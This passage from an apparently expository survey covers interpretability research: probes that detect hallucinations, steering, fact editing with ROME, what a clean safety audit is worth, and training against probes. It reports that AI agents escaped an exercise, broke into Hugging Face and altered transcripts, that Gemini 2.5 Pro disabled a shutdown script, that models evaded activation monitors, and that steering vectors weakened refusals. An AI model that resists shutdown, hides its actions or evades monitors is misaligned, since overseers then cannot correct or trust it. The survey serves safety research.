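Confidence was the better detector in the five larger models. The largest gap in the table is 0.101, for Pythia-6.9B, although the paper's abstract gives 0.157 for that model.

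These results are compatible with those of Obeso and colleagues. In a long answer, a model can phrase the same fact in many ways, so a low probability often reflects the wording rather than uncertainty about the fact. Short answers allow less variation in wording. On trivia questions, token entropy slightly outperformed Obeso and colleagues' linear probe on Llama-3.1-8B (0.94 to 0.92), though not on the 70B model. Obeso and colleagues also trained their probes on about 25,000 labelled responses, while Roy and colleagues had only 500 for each model.

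Roy and colleagues consider timing the main advantage of probes, because a probe can flag a question before the model has written anything. At that point, however, the probes on the five larger models had AUROCs of only 0.60 to 0.66, and the model's probabilities for its first word are also available.

### Missing facts and unused facts

A model can give a wrong answer because it never stored a fact or because it failed to use one it had stored. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) separates these two kinds of error for 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. It counts a fact as stored if the model can produce it after reading the passage that leads up to it, and as known only if the model can also answer four questions about it, two in each direction. For example, one question might ask where the band Oasis played its first gig, and the reverse might ask which band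 played its first gig at the Boardwalk club.

GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95–98% of the facts, but they could not reliably recall 26–34% of them without reasoning, or 11–12% with it. Smaller models had stored fewer. The 1-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 had failed to store 85% of the facts, compared with 23% for the 27-billion-parameter version.

Many of the recall failures concerned rare subjects. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 94.5% of facts from the least-visited pages and 99.5% from the most popular ones. But it directly recalled only 63% of the rare facts it had stored, compared with 85% of the popular ones. Models also answered reversed questions less accurately, though for most of them this gap disappeared when they could choose the answer from a list. These tests used only the models' answers, so they don't show how the activations represent the stored facts.

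A model can also recall each relevant fact and still draw the wrong conclusion. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Hu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) tested models on descriptions that fitted two similar scientists except for one fact that ruled out one of them. In one example, the model had to choose between Enrico Fermi and Albert Einstein for a physicist who "did not formulate the theory of special relativity". A model may choose Einstein because it strongly associates him with relativity. Error rates ranged from 2.5% to 37.2% across eight combinations of model and reasoning setting. In many cases, the model answered separate questions about the relevant facts correctly.

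This gives some hope that reading or editing activations could help. If the right answer is already in the model, an edit might bring it out. However, *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) argues that the information needed to tell right answers from wrong ones is often missing even from a model's internal states. It cites the poor transfer of truth probes and cases where models are confidently wrong. The two positions are compatible, because a model may have stored the right answer without having any reliable signal that the answer it is about to give is wrong.

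### Steering towards truth

A truth direction cannot supply a missing fact, because it is the same list of numbers for every question and cannot contain the answers to all of them. At best, adding it could make the model output a correct answer that it already stores, or a statement that it has none.

Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*, reported the best-known early success. They trained a probe on each attention head of LLaMA-7B, a Meta model, to separate true from false answers to TruthfulQA, the test of common misconceptions. The best probe was 83.3% accurate, and by their measure there was a gap of about 40 percentage points between what probes could detect and what the model answered. They then edited the output h of the 48 heads with the most accurate probes:

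h′ = h + ασθ

Here θ is the head's truth direction, σ is how much its activations normally vary along that direction, and α is the strength of the edit. The edit applies to every token the model writes. The direction from the average false answer to the average true one worked better than the direction the probe had learned, as in other steering experiments.

A model could score perfectly on truth by always replying "I have no comment". The main score therefore multiplies the share of answers that are true by the share that are informative. The table includes Alpaca and Vicuna, versions of LLaMA that developers had trained to follow instructions:

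| Model | True and informative | True |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 30.5% → 43.5% | 31.6% → 49.1% |
| Alpaca | 32.5% → 65.1% | 32.7% → 66.6% |
| Vicuna | 51.5% → 74.0% | 55.6% → 88.6% |

The gains were large, but steering also made fewer of Vicuna's answers informative. The informative share, calculated by dividing the first score by the second, fell from about 93% to 84%. For LLaMA, putting example questions and answers in the prompt scored 49.5%, which was better than steering, and combining the two scored only slightly higher, at 51.4%. On three other sets of factual questions, steering raised LLaMA's accuracy at choosing the right answer by only 1.5 to 4.7 points.

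TruthfulQA is also a favourable test for steering. A large training set probably contains both a popular myth and its correction, so steering only has to make the model more likely to give the correction. It probably contains much less about an obscure person, so steering is less likely to help with a trivia question about them.

#### Detection without correction

Roy and colleagues tested steering on trivia. They used the average difference between activations for right and wrong answers as the steering direction, and added it at six strengths, three positive and three negative. Steering corrected no hallucinations in any of the 42 combinations of model and strength.

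This result is limited evidence against steering. The researchers edited one layer at a time, at a single position just before the model began its answer, while Li and colleagues edited 48 attention heads at every token. The models were also small, and the weakest answered only 10% of the questions correctly, so missing facts probably caused many of the errors.

A rate of exactly zero is puzzling. Roy and colleagues also got zero when the models chose their words partly at random, although even an irrelevant edit should then turn a few wrong answers into right ones by luck. The edits may have been too weak to change the answers much. The researchers consider it possible that they chose the strength or position of the edits poorly.

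Other experiments support the finding that being able to detect an error doesn't guarantee being able to correct it. In the preliminary experiments of *Hallucination as Trajectory Commitment* (2026), probes detected hallucinations with about 80% accuracy, but removing the direction they relied on didn't prevent hallucination, because later layers rebuilt the signal. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) reports that adding a fixed direction did not correct a medical model's errors, although a probe could detect them. Erasing the information that the probe used lowered the model's accuracy by 3.6 percentage points, so the model was apparently using that information for the task.

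In the experiment with invented places, the correct response is to say that the place doesn't exist, so the model needs no missing fact. Galeone and colleagues found that adding the average difference between real and invented questions made Gemma refuse less often and fabricate more. A direction built from the model's output step, towards words such as "No" and "cannot", had more effect on refusal. To compare directions, they used the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles:

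cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

The refusal direction and a detection direction built from cautious opening words were about 83 degrees apart (cosine 0.12). Rotating the detection direction 15 degrees towards refusal worked better than using it unchanged. Refusals of questions about invented things with plausible names, such as the "Treaty of Valmora", rose from 13% to 60%. The model also refused 1.8% of the questions about real things.

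A developer cannot use the cosine to predict whether steering will work. Many different directions separated real from invented things, and two that did so well were almost at right angles to each other. The cosine was also close to chance when the researchers measured it in the same way for a behaviour they could steer easily.

Steering has corrected one kind of hallucination well. *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026) studied an AI agent that sometimes tried to use elements that did not exist on a web page. Steering along a probe's direction fixed up to 85.4% of these errors but made about 7% of the correct choices wrong. An agent normally receives the page's contents in its prompt, so the correct choice was probably available to it, unlike the answer to many trivia questions. The direction was partly specific to the original format, though. When the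 researchers presented the options as a numbered list instead, the share of errors that the same vector fixed fell by about 27 percentage points.

### Using truth signals as a training reward

If a probe can detect errors but adding its direction doesn't correct them, developers can use its scores in another way. The interpretability company Goodfire used them as rewards in reinforcement learning, so that training could find whatever changes to the weights improved the score. Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, describe the method, which they applied to Gemma 3 12B:

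1. One probe finds the factual claims in a long answer, and another estimates the probability that each is a hallucination.
2. When that probability is high, the system asks the model in a separate conversation whether it wants to maintain, retract or correct the claim, and to write a suitable reply.
3. Two further probes estimate whether the retraction or correction succeeds.
4. Reinforcement learning makes replies with high scores more likely. The reward also depends on whether the reply is readable and on topic.

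The researchers trained the probes on examples labeled by Gemini 2.5 Pro with web search. They estimate that using Gemini to compute rewards for the first 300 training steps would have cost about $344,000. The probes cost about $3,800.

The complete system reduced hallucinations by 58%. It generated 32 possible replies to each suspected error and used the probes to select the best. The reduction had three parts:

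| Source of the reduction | Percentage points |
|---|---|
| The trained model hallucinated less even without the probes | 10 |
| Corrections placed in the answer made the model hallucinate less in the rest of it | 35 |
| Retractions and corrections dealt with errors directly | 13 |

A developer who released only the trained model would therefore get a reduction of 10%. The untrained model achieved a reduction of roughly 31% with the probes running and its own corrections placed in the answer. Most of the benefit came from monitoring and interrupting the answer, though training added a substantial further gain.

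The probes caught only 56% of the trained model's hallucinations. The model corrected 22% of those and properly retracted 36%, so it corrected about one in eight of all its hallucinations. Corrections may have been rarer because the model needs to know the right answer to correct a claim, but not to retract it.

The trained model made 63.4 checkable claims per answer, compared with 63.6 before training, so it didn't simply become vaguer. Its scores on ten standard tests barely changed, apart from a two-point fall on the knowledge test MMLU. However, Gemini both labelled the training data and judged the results, so the model may have learned some of Gemini's mistakes.

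This study also provides some evidence that activations contain information missing from the model's words. Using the probes to choose among 256 possible replies gave a success rate nearly 15 percentage points higher than asking Gemma to grade its own replies. Part of the gap may come from extra training, because the probes had learned from Gemini's labels and Gemma's grading had not.

Training a model on a probe's score could teach it to satisfy the probe without becoming more truthful. To make this harder, Prasad and colleagues computed the rewards from the activations of a frozen copy of the original model, which the trained model could affect only through the text it wrote. They found no sign that the trained model had learned to evade the probes, but they leave open whether longer training would change this.

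### Editing single facts

Unlike a truth direction, an edit to the model's weights can add a particular missing fact or update an outdated one. Meng and colleagues introduced ROME, one of the best-known editing methods, in 2022. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) explains how ROME works and tests the assumption behind it.

"Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT", which introduced ROME, first looks for where models store facts, using a form of activation patching called causal tracing. For the prompt "The Space Needle is in the city of", adding random noise to the vectors for "The Space Needle" lowers the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001. The researcher then restores the original activations at one token over a few neighbouring layers and measures how much of the probability returns. A large recovery suggests that those layers carry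 the fact. On average, the largest effects came from fairly early feed-forward layers, so ROME edits one of these.

ROME treats a matrix W in that layer as a memory. The last token of the subject produces an input vector k, and the matrix turns it into an output, Wk. ROME searches for an output m that would make the model give the new answer, then changes the matrix so that k produces m. The simplest such change is:

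Δ = (m − Wk)kᵀ / (k · k)

With this change, (W + Δ)k = m. For another subject with input q, the output changes by:

Δq = (m − Wk)(k · q) / (k · k)

If k · q is half as large as k · k, the other subject receives half of the change. Editing a fact about the Space Needle could therefore alter the model's answers about similar landmarks. ROME reduces this effect by using statistics about the inputs that many other subjects produce.

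Hase and colleagues tested whether edits work best where causal tracing locates a fact, as they should if editing replaces the stored fact. They used ROME to overwrite 652 facts in GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, at several layers. At layer 6, which ROME normally edits in GPT-J, facts with stronger tracing effects were slightly harder to overwrite (a correlation of −0.13). In most other layers, the correlation was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in editing success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%.

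A successful edit therefore doesn't show where the model stores a fact. ROME can insert a strong new signal that overrides the old answer, wherever that answer came from. Causal tracing may still correctly describe how the unedited model recalls the fact. Hase and colleagues found a relationship between tracing results and editing success when they changed the editing task to resemble causal tracing more closely, but even then the choice of layer predicted success much better than the tracing results did.

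#### Side effects

An edit can produce the right words without changing what the model represents about the subject. *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes an edit that changes the mother tongue of the actress Danielle Darrieux from French to English. The edited model completes both "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is" and "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not" with "English". All nine editing methods tested in the paper failed such negated prompts on all four datasets.

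Unedited language models also sometimes mishandle negation, so this test alone might exaggerate the problem. But the methods also did significantly worse when Liu and colleagues asked the edited models whether the new statement was true or false. The edits apparently linked "Darrieux" to "English" more than they created a new belief about her mother tongue.

Problems can also build up when developers make many edits. Anand (2026), in *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability*, made 1,000 edits to models with about 7 billion parameters. The methods included MEMIT, which extends ROME to many facts at once; AlphaEdit, which tries to protect unrelated knowledge; and LoRA fine-tuning, which doesn't depend on locating facts. In three of five combinations of model and method, the edited model's performance on MMLU fell to random guessing. The usual measure of editing success was still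 100%, because it covers only whether the model gives the new answers.

Even edits that left MMLU scores intact could damage a model's judgement. Anand gave the models passages that contradicted what they had learned about facts outside the set of edits, and measured which answer they preferred:

M = log P(competing answer) − log P(remembered answer)

An unedited model has very different values of M for different facts and passages. After 1,000 edits with carefully tuned LoRA, Qwen2.5-7B had exactly the same MMLU score as before, but when a passage made a false claim, the model's preferences varied 36% less from fact to fact. MEMIT had a similar effect. Random weight changes of similar size had almost no effect, so the damage came from the edits, not just from disturbing the weights.

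Anand then tested the models with documents from a search system. For each question, the model received one correct document, one outdated one and one misleading one, which is a harder mixture than most users would encounter. Accuracy fell from 59.2% before editing to 47.1% after editing with LoRA and 45.4% with MEMIT. A model edited many times may therefore be worse at using documents, the main alternative to editing, which developers often use to supply missing facts.

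## Could these tools show that a model is safe?

To show that a model is safe, a developer needs evidence that no serious problem remains, which is harder to get than evidence of a problem. An audit that uncovers one hidden motive is useful even if it misses several others, and researchers can check the finding against transcripts or training data. But when an audit finds nothing, the result is informative only if the audit would probably have found a problem if there were one to find.

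### What a clean audit is worth

Suppose that 100 out of 1,000 models have a hidden problem, and that an audit never raises a false alarm. If the audit detects 15% of the problems, it passes 85 of the flawed models along with the 900 sound ones. Of the 985 models that pass, 8.6% have a hidden problem, only slightly less than the 10% before the audit. If the audit detects 95% of the problems, only 5 of the 905 models that pass have one, or 0.55%.

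In general, if p is the probability of a problem before the audit and d is the detection rate, the probability after a clean audit is:

p(1 − d) / (p(1 − d) + 1 − p)

| Detection rate | Chance of a hidden problem after a clean audit, starting from 10% |
|---|---|
| 15% | 8.6% |
| 50% | 5.3% |
| 75% | 2.7% |
| 95% | 0.55% |
| 99.1% | 0.10% |

The 15% row is close to the success rate of auditors with NLAs in the hidden-motive game of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues. The 75% row matches the neuron audits by Shone and Dunlap, though their auditor could compare each model with an earlier version. The last row shows what a high standard would require. Nanda (2025) tentatively suggests in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* that "highly reliable" might mean a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe. A developer who starts out thinking a model has a 10% chance of a hidden problem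 would need an audit that misses fewer than one problem in a hundred to become 99.9% sure that the model has none.

The result also depends on how likely a problem was thought to be before the audit, which people dispute. Someone who starts at 50% would still put the chance of a problem at 4.8% after a clean audit with a 95% detection rate. People who agree about how good a tool is can therefore still disagree about whether the model is safe.

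Repeating a weak audit helps only if a later audit might catch what an earlier one missed. If ten independent audits with a 15% detection rate all found nothing, the chance of a hidden problem would fall from 10% to 2.1%. But suppose the tool can never detect half of all problems, perhaps because they involve concepts missing from its dictionary, and detects the other half 30% of the time. Its average detection rate is still 15%, yet ten clean audits would leave a 5.4% chance of a problem, and further clean audits could never bring it below 5.3%.

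### Measuring the detection rate

To measure a detection rate, researchers need many models that they already know to have a problem. If a tool finds the problem in ten models out of ten, its true detection rate could still be as low as 74%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Researchers would need 59 successes out of 59 to support a claim that the detection rate is at least 95%, and about 330 out of 330 for at least 99.1%.

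Confirmed cases of deception outside experiments are scarce. In April 2025, Amodei wrote that nobody had seen solid evidence of deception or power-seeking in truly real-world settings, because nobody could catch a model "red-handed" thinking deceitful thoughts. Cases have accumulated since. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) mentions attacks by AI systems on real people's computers and attempts to cover up disallowed actions.

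A real incident tests these tools only if somebody reads the activations. In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI escaped from a cybersecurity exercise and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Henry (2026) points out in *Unread, Not Unreadable* that the outside investigators worked mainly from about 1,300 transcripts and could not query the main model involved. Their 91-page report never mentions activations. The agents had also altered parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts the investigators evaluated. The incident therefore doesn't show whether a probe or an NLA would have given a warning.

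Known cases are also unrepresentative, because they are the ones somebody noticed. A tool might detect all of them and still miss problems that don't show in a model's behaviour, and detecting those problems is the main reason to want the tool.

Researchers mostly get around the shortage by creating the problem themselves. Amodei describes an experiment in which one team at Anthropic gave a model a flaw, such as a tendency to exploit a loophole in a task, and other teams tried to identify it. Several succeeded, some with the help of interpretability tools. But these teams knew there was something to find, and a model trained to misbehave may differ from one that comes to misbehave without anyone intending it. For example, a flaw added by brief fine-tuning may stand out against the rest of the model, while one that developed gradually throughout training may be mixed up with the model's ordinary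 abilities.

The difference could also lead researchers to underrate these tools. A reader of Nanda's essay argues that companies put much more effort into making commercial models sound friendly than researchers put into how their test models talk. Asking a model about its goals may therefore work better with a test model than with a commercial one. If so, reading activations would have a greater advantage over reading text in commercial models than in the test models used in experiments.

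Even a well-measured rate might not apply to the next model. *Technical primer* (2026), an introduction to monitoring from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), warns that the limits of many monitoring techniques are poorly understood and that some of the most useful ones could become less effective as AI develops.

### Could developers understand the whole model?

A developer who understood everything a model does would not need a detection rate, because no problem would go unnoticed. Researchers disagree about whether anyone can get close to such complete understanding.

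Nanda once believed that interpretability was the only realistic path to highly reliable safeguards, but now thinks that no current line of research will produce them for systems far more capable than people. One reason is that a researcher who finds no mechanism for deception may have missed it, and nobody knows whether understanding 90%, 99% or 99.99% of a model would be enough. The tools also have built-in errors, such as the part of an activation that a sparse autoencoder fails to rebuild. More generally, Nanda thinks it implausible that anyone could be very confident about a complex property of a complex system in situations that nobody can predict.

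One reader replied that a developer who understood 99.9% of a model could run only that part, leaving out any mechanism for deception in the rest. Incomplete understanding could then still provide safety, provided that the reduced model was useful. Another reader answered that existing explanations cover perhaps 20–50% of the small parts of models they try to explain. A tool might also count a component as understood even though its exact strengths carry information that the explanation leaves out, and the unexplained mechanism would then remain in the reduced model.

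Nanda does not recommend relying on text instead, because a capable model could behave well whenever it suspected a test. In the interview *Neel Nanda on the race to read AI minds*, Nanda doubts that interpretability or anything else can guarantee that a model isn't deceptive. The essay recommends combining imperfect safeguards that make different mistakes. Suppose that two tools each detect 60% of problems. If their misses are independent, clean results from both would lower the chance of a problem from 10% to 1.7%. If they always miss the same problems, the chance would fall only to 4.3%, the same as with one tool.

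Ten days after Nanda's essay, Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) published a more radical criticism, *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*. They argue that trying to explain models neuron by neuron and circuit by circuit rests on a mistaken idea of what models are. Meteorologists don't forecast the weather by tracking every molecule, and psychologists don't explain a decision by adding up the contributions of neurons. A large model's weights take up terabytes, so an explanation short enough for a person to grasp has to omit most of the detail. Some of that detail deals with unusual cases that no simple rule covers, and these cases are often the dangerous ones.

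They also point to problems with the field's earlier results. In 2020, researchers set layers of an image model to random values. Some maps meant to show which parts of an image the model relied on barely changed. A 2021 study found a clear pattern in the sentences that most strongly activated a neuron, but the pattern disappeared in a different dataset. In 2023, DeepMind researchers spent months identifying the parts of a 70-billion-parameter model that handled one task, and those parts explained less of the model's behavior when the format of the task changed slightly.

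Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend reading and editing activations with the top-down approach of *Representation Engineering*, the paper by Zou and colleagues that Hendrycks co-wrote. But their argument about unusual cases applies to that approach too. A direction is an average over examples, and Tan and colleagues found that steering vectors that worked on average could have the opposite effect on individual questions. The argument is therefore a good reason to doubt that any short description could show a model to be safe. Their claim that returns from interpretability had been "roughly nonexistent" is less convincing now, because Anthropic's audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5 later that year exposed a weakness in the company's own safety tests.

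*Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* cautions against dismissing a whole field because of its record so far. Reinforcement learning was deeply unfashionable until 2022, when it suddenly became the most popular topic in AI. The essay therefore advises judging interpretability one claim at a time.

In the personal essay *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, Gao (2025), a researcher at OpenAI, argues for aiming at full understanding. Gao compares current methods to finding a software fault by printing a few values at a time, and full understanding to using a debugger, which lets a programmer watch the program run. Developers who know why a safety method works have a better idea of when it will stop working, which matters if future systems are very different from today's.

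Gao offers some evidence of progress. In 2022, researchers traced one simple behaviour to more than two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels. Gao's team can now explain similarly complex behaviours with about half a dozen channels and neurons. But the team works with small models that it builds from scratch to have few connections, so the comparison with an ordinary model is not quite fair. The team next hopes to build an interpretable equivalent of GPT-1, OpenAI's first GPT model, from 2018.

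Gao also reports that every existing technique scores exactly zero on the strictest tests of understanding that researchers can devise. One such test replaces a model's activations with values predicted from the explanations and checks whether the model still works as well. Gao sees this as a reason to keep working, but admits that full understanding might not be possible. A critic replying to the essay doubts that full understanding is possible, because being certain of an explanation requires ruling out hidden structure anywhere else in the model that would make it wrong. Models also sometimes compensate when researchers disable a part, which makes it hard to tell what that part was doing.

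How hard this project would be depends partly on whether neurons are readable, which is disputed, as described earlier. But even a complete set of accurate neuron descriptions would not show how hundreds of thousands of neurons act together in untested situations.

### Practical tasks and the 2027 aim

In December 2025, Nanda's team at Google DeepMind explained in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* why it had given up trying to reverse-engineer whole models. The team now chooses a practical problem relevant to the safety of advanced AI and measures progress with a proxy task, a smaller test it can run on today's models. It tries simple methods before complicated ones, whether or not they involve activations.

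In one of its examples, the researchers did not need access to activations. Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of math problems, which looked like an attempt at self-preservation. The researchers read its written reasoning and suspected that conflicting instructions were the cause. When they stated in the prompt that shutdown took priority over everything else, the model always complied.

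With this approach, researchers may get better at the proxy task without getting closer to the real goal. The DeepMind team acknowledges this danger and gives the example of a lie detector that catches only explicit thoughts such as "I should lie now". The detector would do very well on a test of such cases but fail against a model that deceived people more subtly. The team recommends regularly looking for ways a task could mislead. *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, a review that broadly supports the change of direction, objects that the team never explains how a researcher would notice that a task had stopped measuring progress toward the goal. For hidden deception, a researcher would need confirmed cases that the tool had missed, which researchers lack.

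Practical tasks can show that a tool beats the alternatives at a particular job, which is enough to justify using it as an extra safeguard, but they can't show that nothing else is wrong with the model. *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* argues that each camp has something right and something missing, and that the practical camp is right that research needs to be grounded in real behaviour and data.

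Anthropic has moved in the same direction. In an update published on 3 December 2026, Lindsey explains that the company's interpretability team used to focus mainly on breaking models into understandable parts and describing how they interact. Over the past year, the team has prioritised work likely to affect safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. This includes monitoring for misaligned thinking that models don't write down and tracing the causes of unwanted behaviour, alongside basic research on how models think and generalise.

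Lindsey gives urgency as a reason for the change. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so developers can learn less from what it writes. Investigations of real incidents also often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted. These reasons show a growing need for the tools, but they are not evidence that the tools have become reliable.

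Amodei aimed for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. As of early December 2026, published results do not show that Anthropic has reached this goal. If "most" means more than half, the neuron audits would meet that threshold, but only for flaws that researchers had added by fine-tuning. Auditors in the hidden-motive game fell far short of it without the training data, and Anthropic considered its readings from Claude Mythos 5's real break-ins inconclusive by themselves.

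Amodei also made a longer-term forecast, betting strongly that interpretability would become a sophisticated and reliable way to diagnose even very advanced AI within five to ten years. That means 2030 to 2035, so the forecast could still come true. But Amodei worried that this might be too late, because AI systems equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could exist by 2026 or 2027. Nanda suggests that such systems could speed up interpretability, for example by inspecting every feature in a sparse autoencoder, and is therefore unsure about the essay's own pessimism.

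For now, Amodei opposes laws that would make companies scan their models, because it isn't clear what such a law should require. Amodei would instead have companies disclose how they use interpretability to test models before release.

### What happens when readings guide training

When a tool finds a problem in a model, an obvious way for the developer to try to remove it is to train the model until the tool stops detecting it, but this training can change the tool's reading without changing the model's behaviour.

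The earlier probe for harmful requests had the direction (2, 0) and the midpoint (2, 1). A typical harmful request produces the activation (3, 1) and scores 2, while a typical harmless one produces (1, 1) and scores −2. Later layers might respond to the sum of the activation's two numbers, with the model giving harmful help when the sum is 4. Training the model to lower the probe's score could then change the harmful activation to (1, 3). The probe would classify the request as harmless because its score falls to −2, but the model would still give harmful help because the sum is still 4.

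A new probe would catch the change. The averages are now (1, 3) for harmful requests and (1, 1) for harmless ones, so the new direction is (0, 2) and the new midpoint is (1, 2). The harmful request scores 2 again. If the developer keeps retraining the probe as the model changes, shifting information from one number to another lowers the score only briefly, and changing the behaviour may become the easier way to keep it low.

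*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026), from researchers in Zurich and Tübingen, tested both approaches. At each step, the model wrote answers, and probes gave every token a score z, with positive scores indicating harm or dishonesty. With one probe, the loss for a token was:

loss = max(0, 1 + z)

The loss reaches zero once the score is −1 or lower, so moving the score further to the safe side does not reduce the loss. A second penalty kept the model's answers to ordinary requests close to those of the original model. The researchers either left the probes fixed throughout training or updated them after every change to the model, using the same labelled examples.

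Training against fixed probes moved the models' activations to the safe side but left the models nearly as harmful. Training against updated probes made them substantially less harmful, and the researchers could choose versions that kept at least 95% of the original's general ability. This method balanced safety and usefulness better than DPO or steering did with the same amount of data. The researchers also trained Qwen3-14B against probes for dishonesty. When asked for an article proving that *Tyrannosaurus rex* never existed, the original model complied, while the retrained one replied that the dinosaur was real.

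After the model was trained, a new probe could still detect harm or dishonesty about as well as one trained on the original model. The paper presents this as evidence against a rule that developers should never train on interpretability signals.

Training against harmfulness probes didn't always change behaviour in the way a developer would expect, though. The models rarely refused dangerous requests, and often reinterpreted them as innocent ones instead. When asked about making a bomb, one model gave a recipe for chicken fajitas, which it called a "bomb dish". The user gets nothing dangerous, but the probe wasn't designed to teach models to misread requests, and a developer who looked only at the probe's scores wouldn't know that the model had learned to do so.

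The evidence comes from three models with 7 to 14 billion parameters and two properties for which labelled examples exist. It doesn't show what would happen with much stronger training or a more capable model. Updating a probe also requires labels that remain correct. If a model developed a kind of deception absent from the labelled examples, retraining the probe on those examples might not help.

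Other experiments suggest that whether a model learns to evade a probe depends on the training method. In *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity*, Wehner and Fritz (2025) found that adding a probe penalty to ordinary fine-tuning on toxic text reduced toxicity only modestly, did no better than simpler methods and let the model partly evade the probe. When they used a probe's scores to choose preferred answers for DPO, toxicity remained detectable. They don't know why the two methods differ, and their measurements varied a lot during training. More generally, researchers have shown that models can evade monitors that read their activations.

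Prasad and colleagues avoided part of the problem by reading a frozen copy of the original model, so the model in training could not lower its score by rearranging its own activations. However, the frozen copy has access only to the text, so it can't reveal what the trained model represents but doesn't write. Counterfactual reflection training doesn't use a reading as its target.

### Keeping some tools out of training

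Amodei advises treating interpretability as a hidden exam. A company could do this by training against some probes and reserving other tools for the final audit. This would help with a weakness in his comparison with medicine, in which a doctor scans a patient, gives a drug and scans again. The second scan is informative because the drug doesn't act on the scanner. If developers train a model directly on the results of interpretability tools, the training may change what the tools detect without fixing the underlying problem.

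A reserved tool can still fail in the same way as the tools used in training. In the two-number example, a second probe that also relied on the first number would give the same false reassurance, even if the developer had never used it in training. A reserved tool should therefore work differently, for instance by describing activations in words instead of measuring them along a direction. Even then, both tools could rely on the same part of the activation.

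Developers can also train against a reserved tool indirectly. Suppose a company audits a model, finds a problem, changes the training data and tries again until a version passes. If every version still has the problem and the audit independently misses it 25% of the time, at least one of the first eight versions has a 90% chance of passing. The company has then selected a model for its clean reading without ever training on the readings. A reader of Gao's essay similarly argues that any use of these tools creates an incentive to hide problems, although this effect should build more slowly when developers choose between methods by their effect on a reading than when they train on it directly.

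Secrecy could also fail if a company accidentally trained on readings of activations, as Anthropic did with some of its models' written reasoning.

The policy also means giving up a possible way to improve models. Goodfire, which develops interpretability tools commercially, takes the opposite view. Its *Intentional Design* argues that interpretability should let developers steer training, and compares current practice to driving a bus with a fogged-up mirror and a steering wheel that isn't properly connected. A company could get some of that benefit by training on probes that it keeps updating, while using its reserved tools rarely and recording every use. It could then report how many versions failed the final audit before one passed. People outside the company would need that number to judge how much the passing result shows.

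## How reading and editing can do harm

The sixth premise is that reading and editing activations do more good than harm. A developer can cause harm by accident if a steering vector meant for a harmless purpose also weakens a model's refusals. People can also misuse the tools deliberately, for example to remove a model's safeguards or secretly influence its users. Research on activations might also speed up AI development, leaving less time to make AI safe.

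### How a harmless vector can weaken refusals

*Steering Externalities* (Xiong, He and colleagues, 2026) tested two vectors that a company might use to improve a product. One made models refuse fewer harmless requests, and the other made them answer more often in valid JSON, a format that other software can read. The researchers built both from harmless examples, and both worked. On Gemma-7B, the first cut refusals of harmless requests from 18% to 1%, and the second raised the share of valid JSON answers from 69% to 81%.

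The researchers then sent 400 harmful requests to three small models. With the first vector, the share of these requests that Llama-3-8B fulfilled rose from 2% to 38.5%, while its refusals of harmless requests fell only from 2% to zero. The JSON vector raised the share on Llama-2-7B from 0% to 11.5%. An automated jailbreak that keeps rewriting a request until it works succeeded against Llama-2-7B 77% of the time without either vector, 89% with the JSON vector and 95% with the first vector.

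The first vector was meant to reduce refusals, so its effect is easy to understand. The JSON vector probably works partly through the first few words of the answer. A refusal usually opens with words such as "Sorry, I can't", while JSON opens with a bracket, and a model that has begun an answer tends to continue it. Xiong and colleagues found that steering changed the model's word probabilities most at the start of the answer.

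A vector can also overlap with the direction that a model uses for refusal. Suppose that a model refuses whenever the first number in an activation is above 2, and that a harmful request produces (3, 1). A developer adds a vector for some harmless trait, (−1.5, 4), which lies mostly along the second number:

(3, 1) + (−1.5, 4) = (1.5, 5)

The model now shows the trait but no longer refuses. If the developer first removes the part of the vector that opposes refusal, leaving (0, 4), the result is (3, 5), and the model shows the trait and still refuses.

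Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, looked for this overlap in six open models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. Depending on the trait, steering raised the attack success rate by as much as 57 percentage points or lowered it by as much as 50. Vectors for sycophancy and self-awareness tended to weaken refusals, while one for coordinating with other AI systems strengthened them, so it is hard to predict a vector's effect on safety from the name of its trait. The angle between the vector and the refusal direction predicted the effect much better. Under one simple jailbreak, it explained at least 85% of the variation in attack success between vectors in five of the models, but almost none in the smallest.

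These experiments used small or medium-sized open models, but a similar finding comes from a leading closed one. *White-Box Interpretability*, a summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that steering that model towards positive emotions made it take more destructive actions, and steering it towards negative ones made it take fewer.

### Separating the safety cost from the useful effect

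A model can refuse through several directions, so removing only the known refusal direction from a steering vector may not be enough. In *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, Li and Kasneci (August 2026) instead searched for the direction that did the most damage. They wanted a direction whose removal would make the steered model refuse harmful requests at least as often as the unsteered one, while keeping the trait almost as strong as before and avoiding new refusals of harmless requests. To remove a direction, they subtracted the vector's component along it, as Azizi and colleagues did with sharp directions, and scaled the result back to the vector's original length.

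They tested vectors for corrigibility (willingness to accept correction), power-seeking and self-awareness. The table gives attack success rates averaged over all three traits and seven ways of making a harmful request, followed by the rate for the worst combination:

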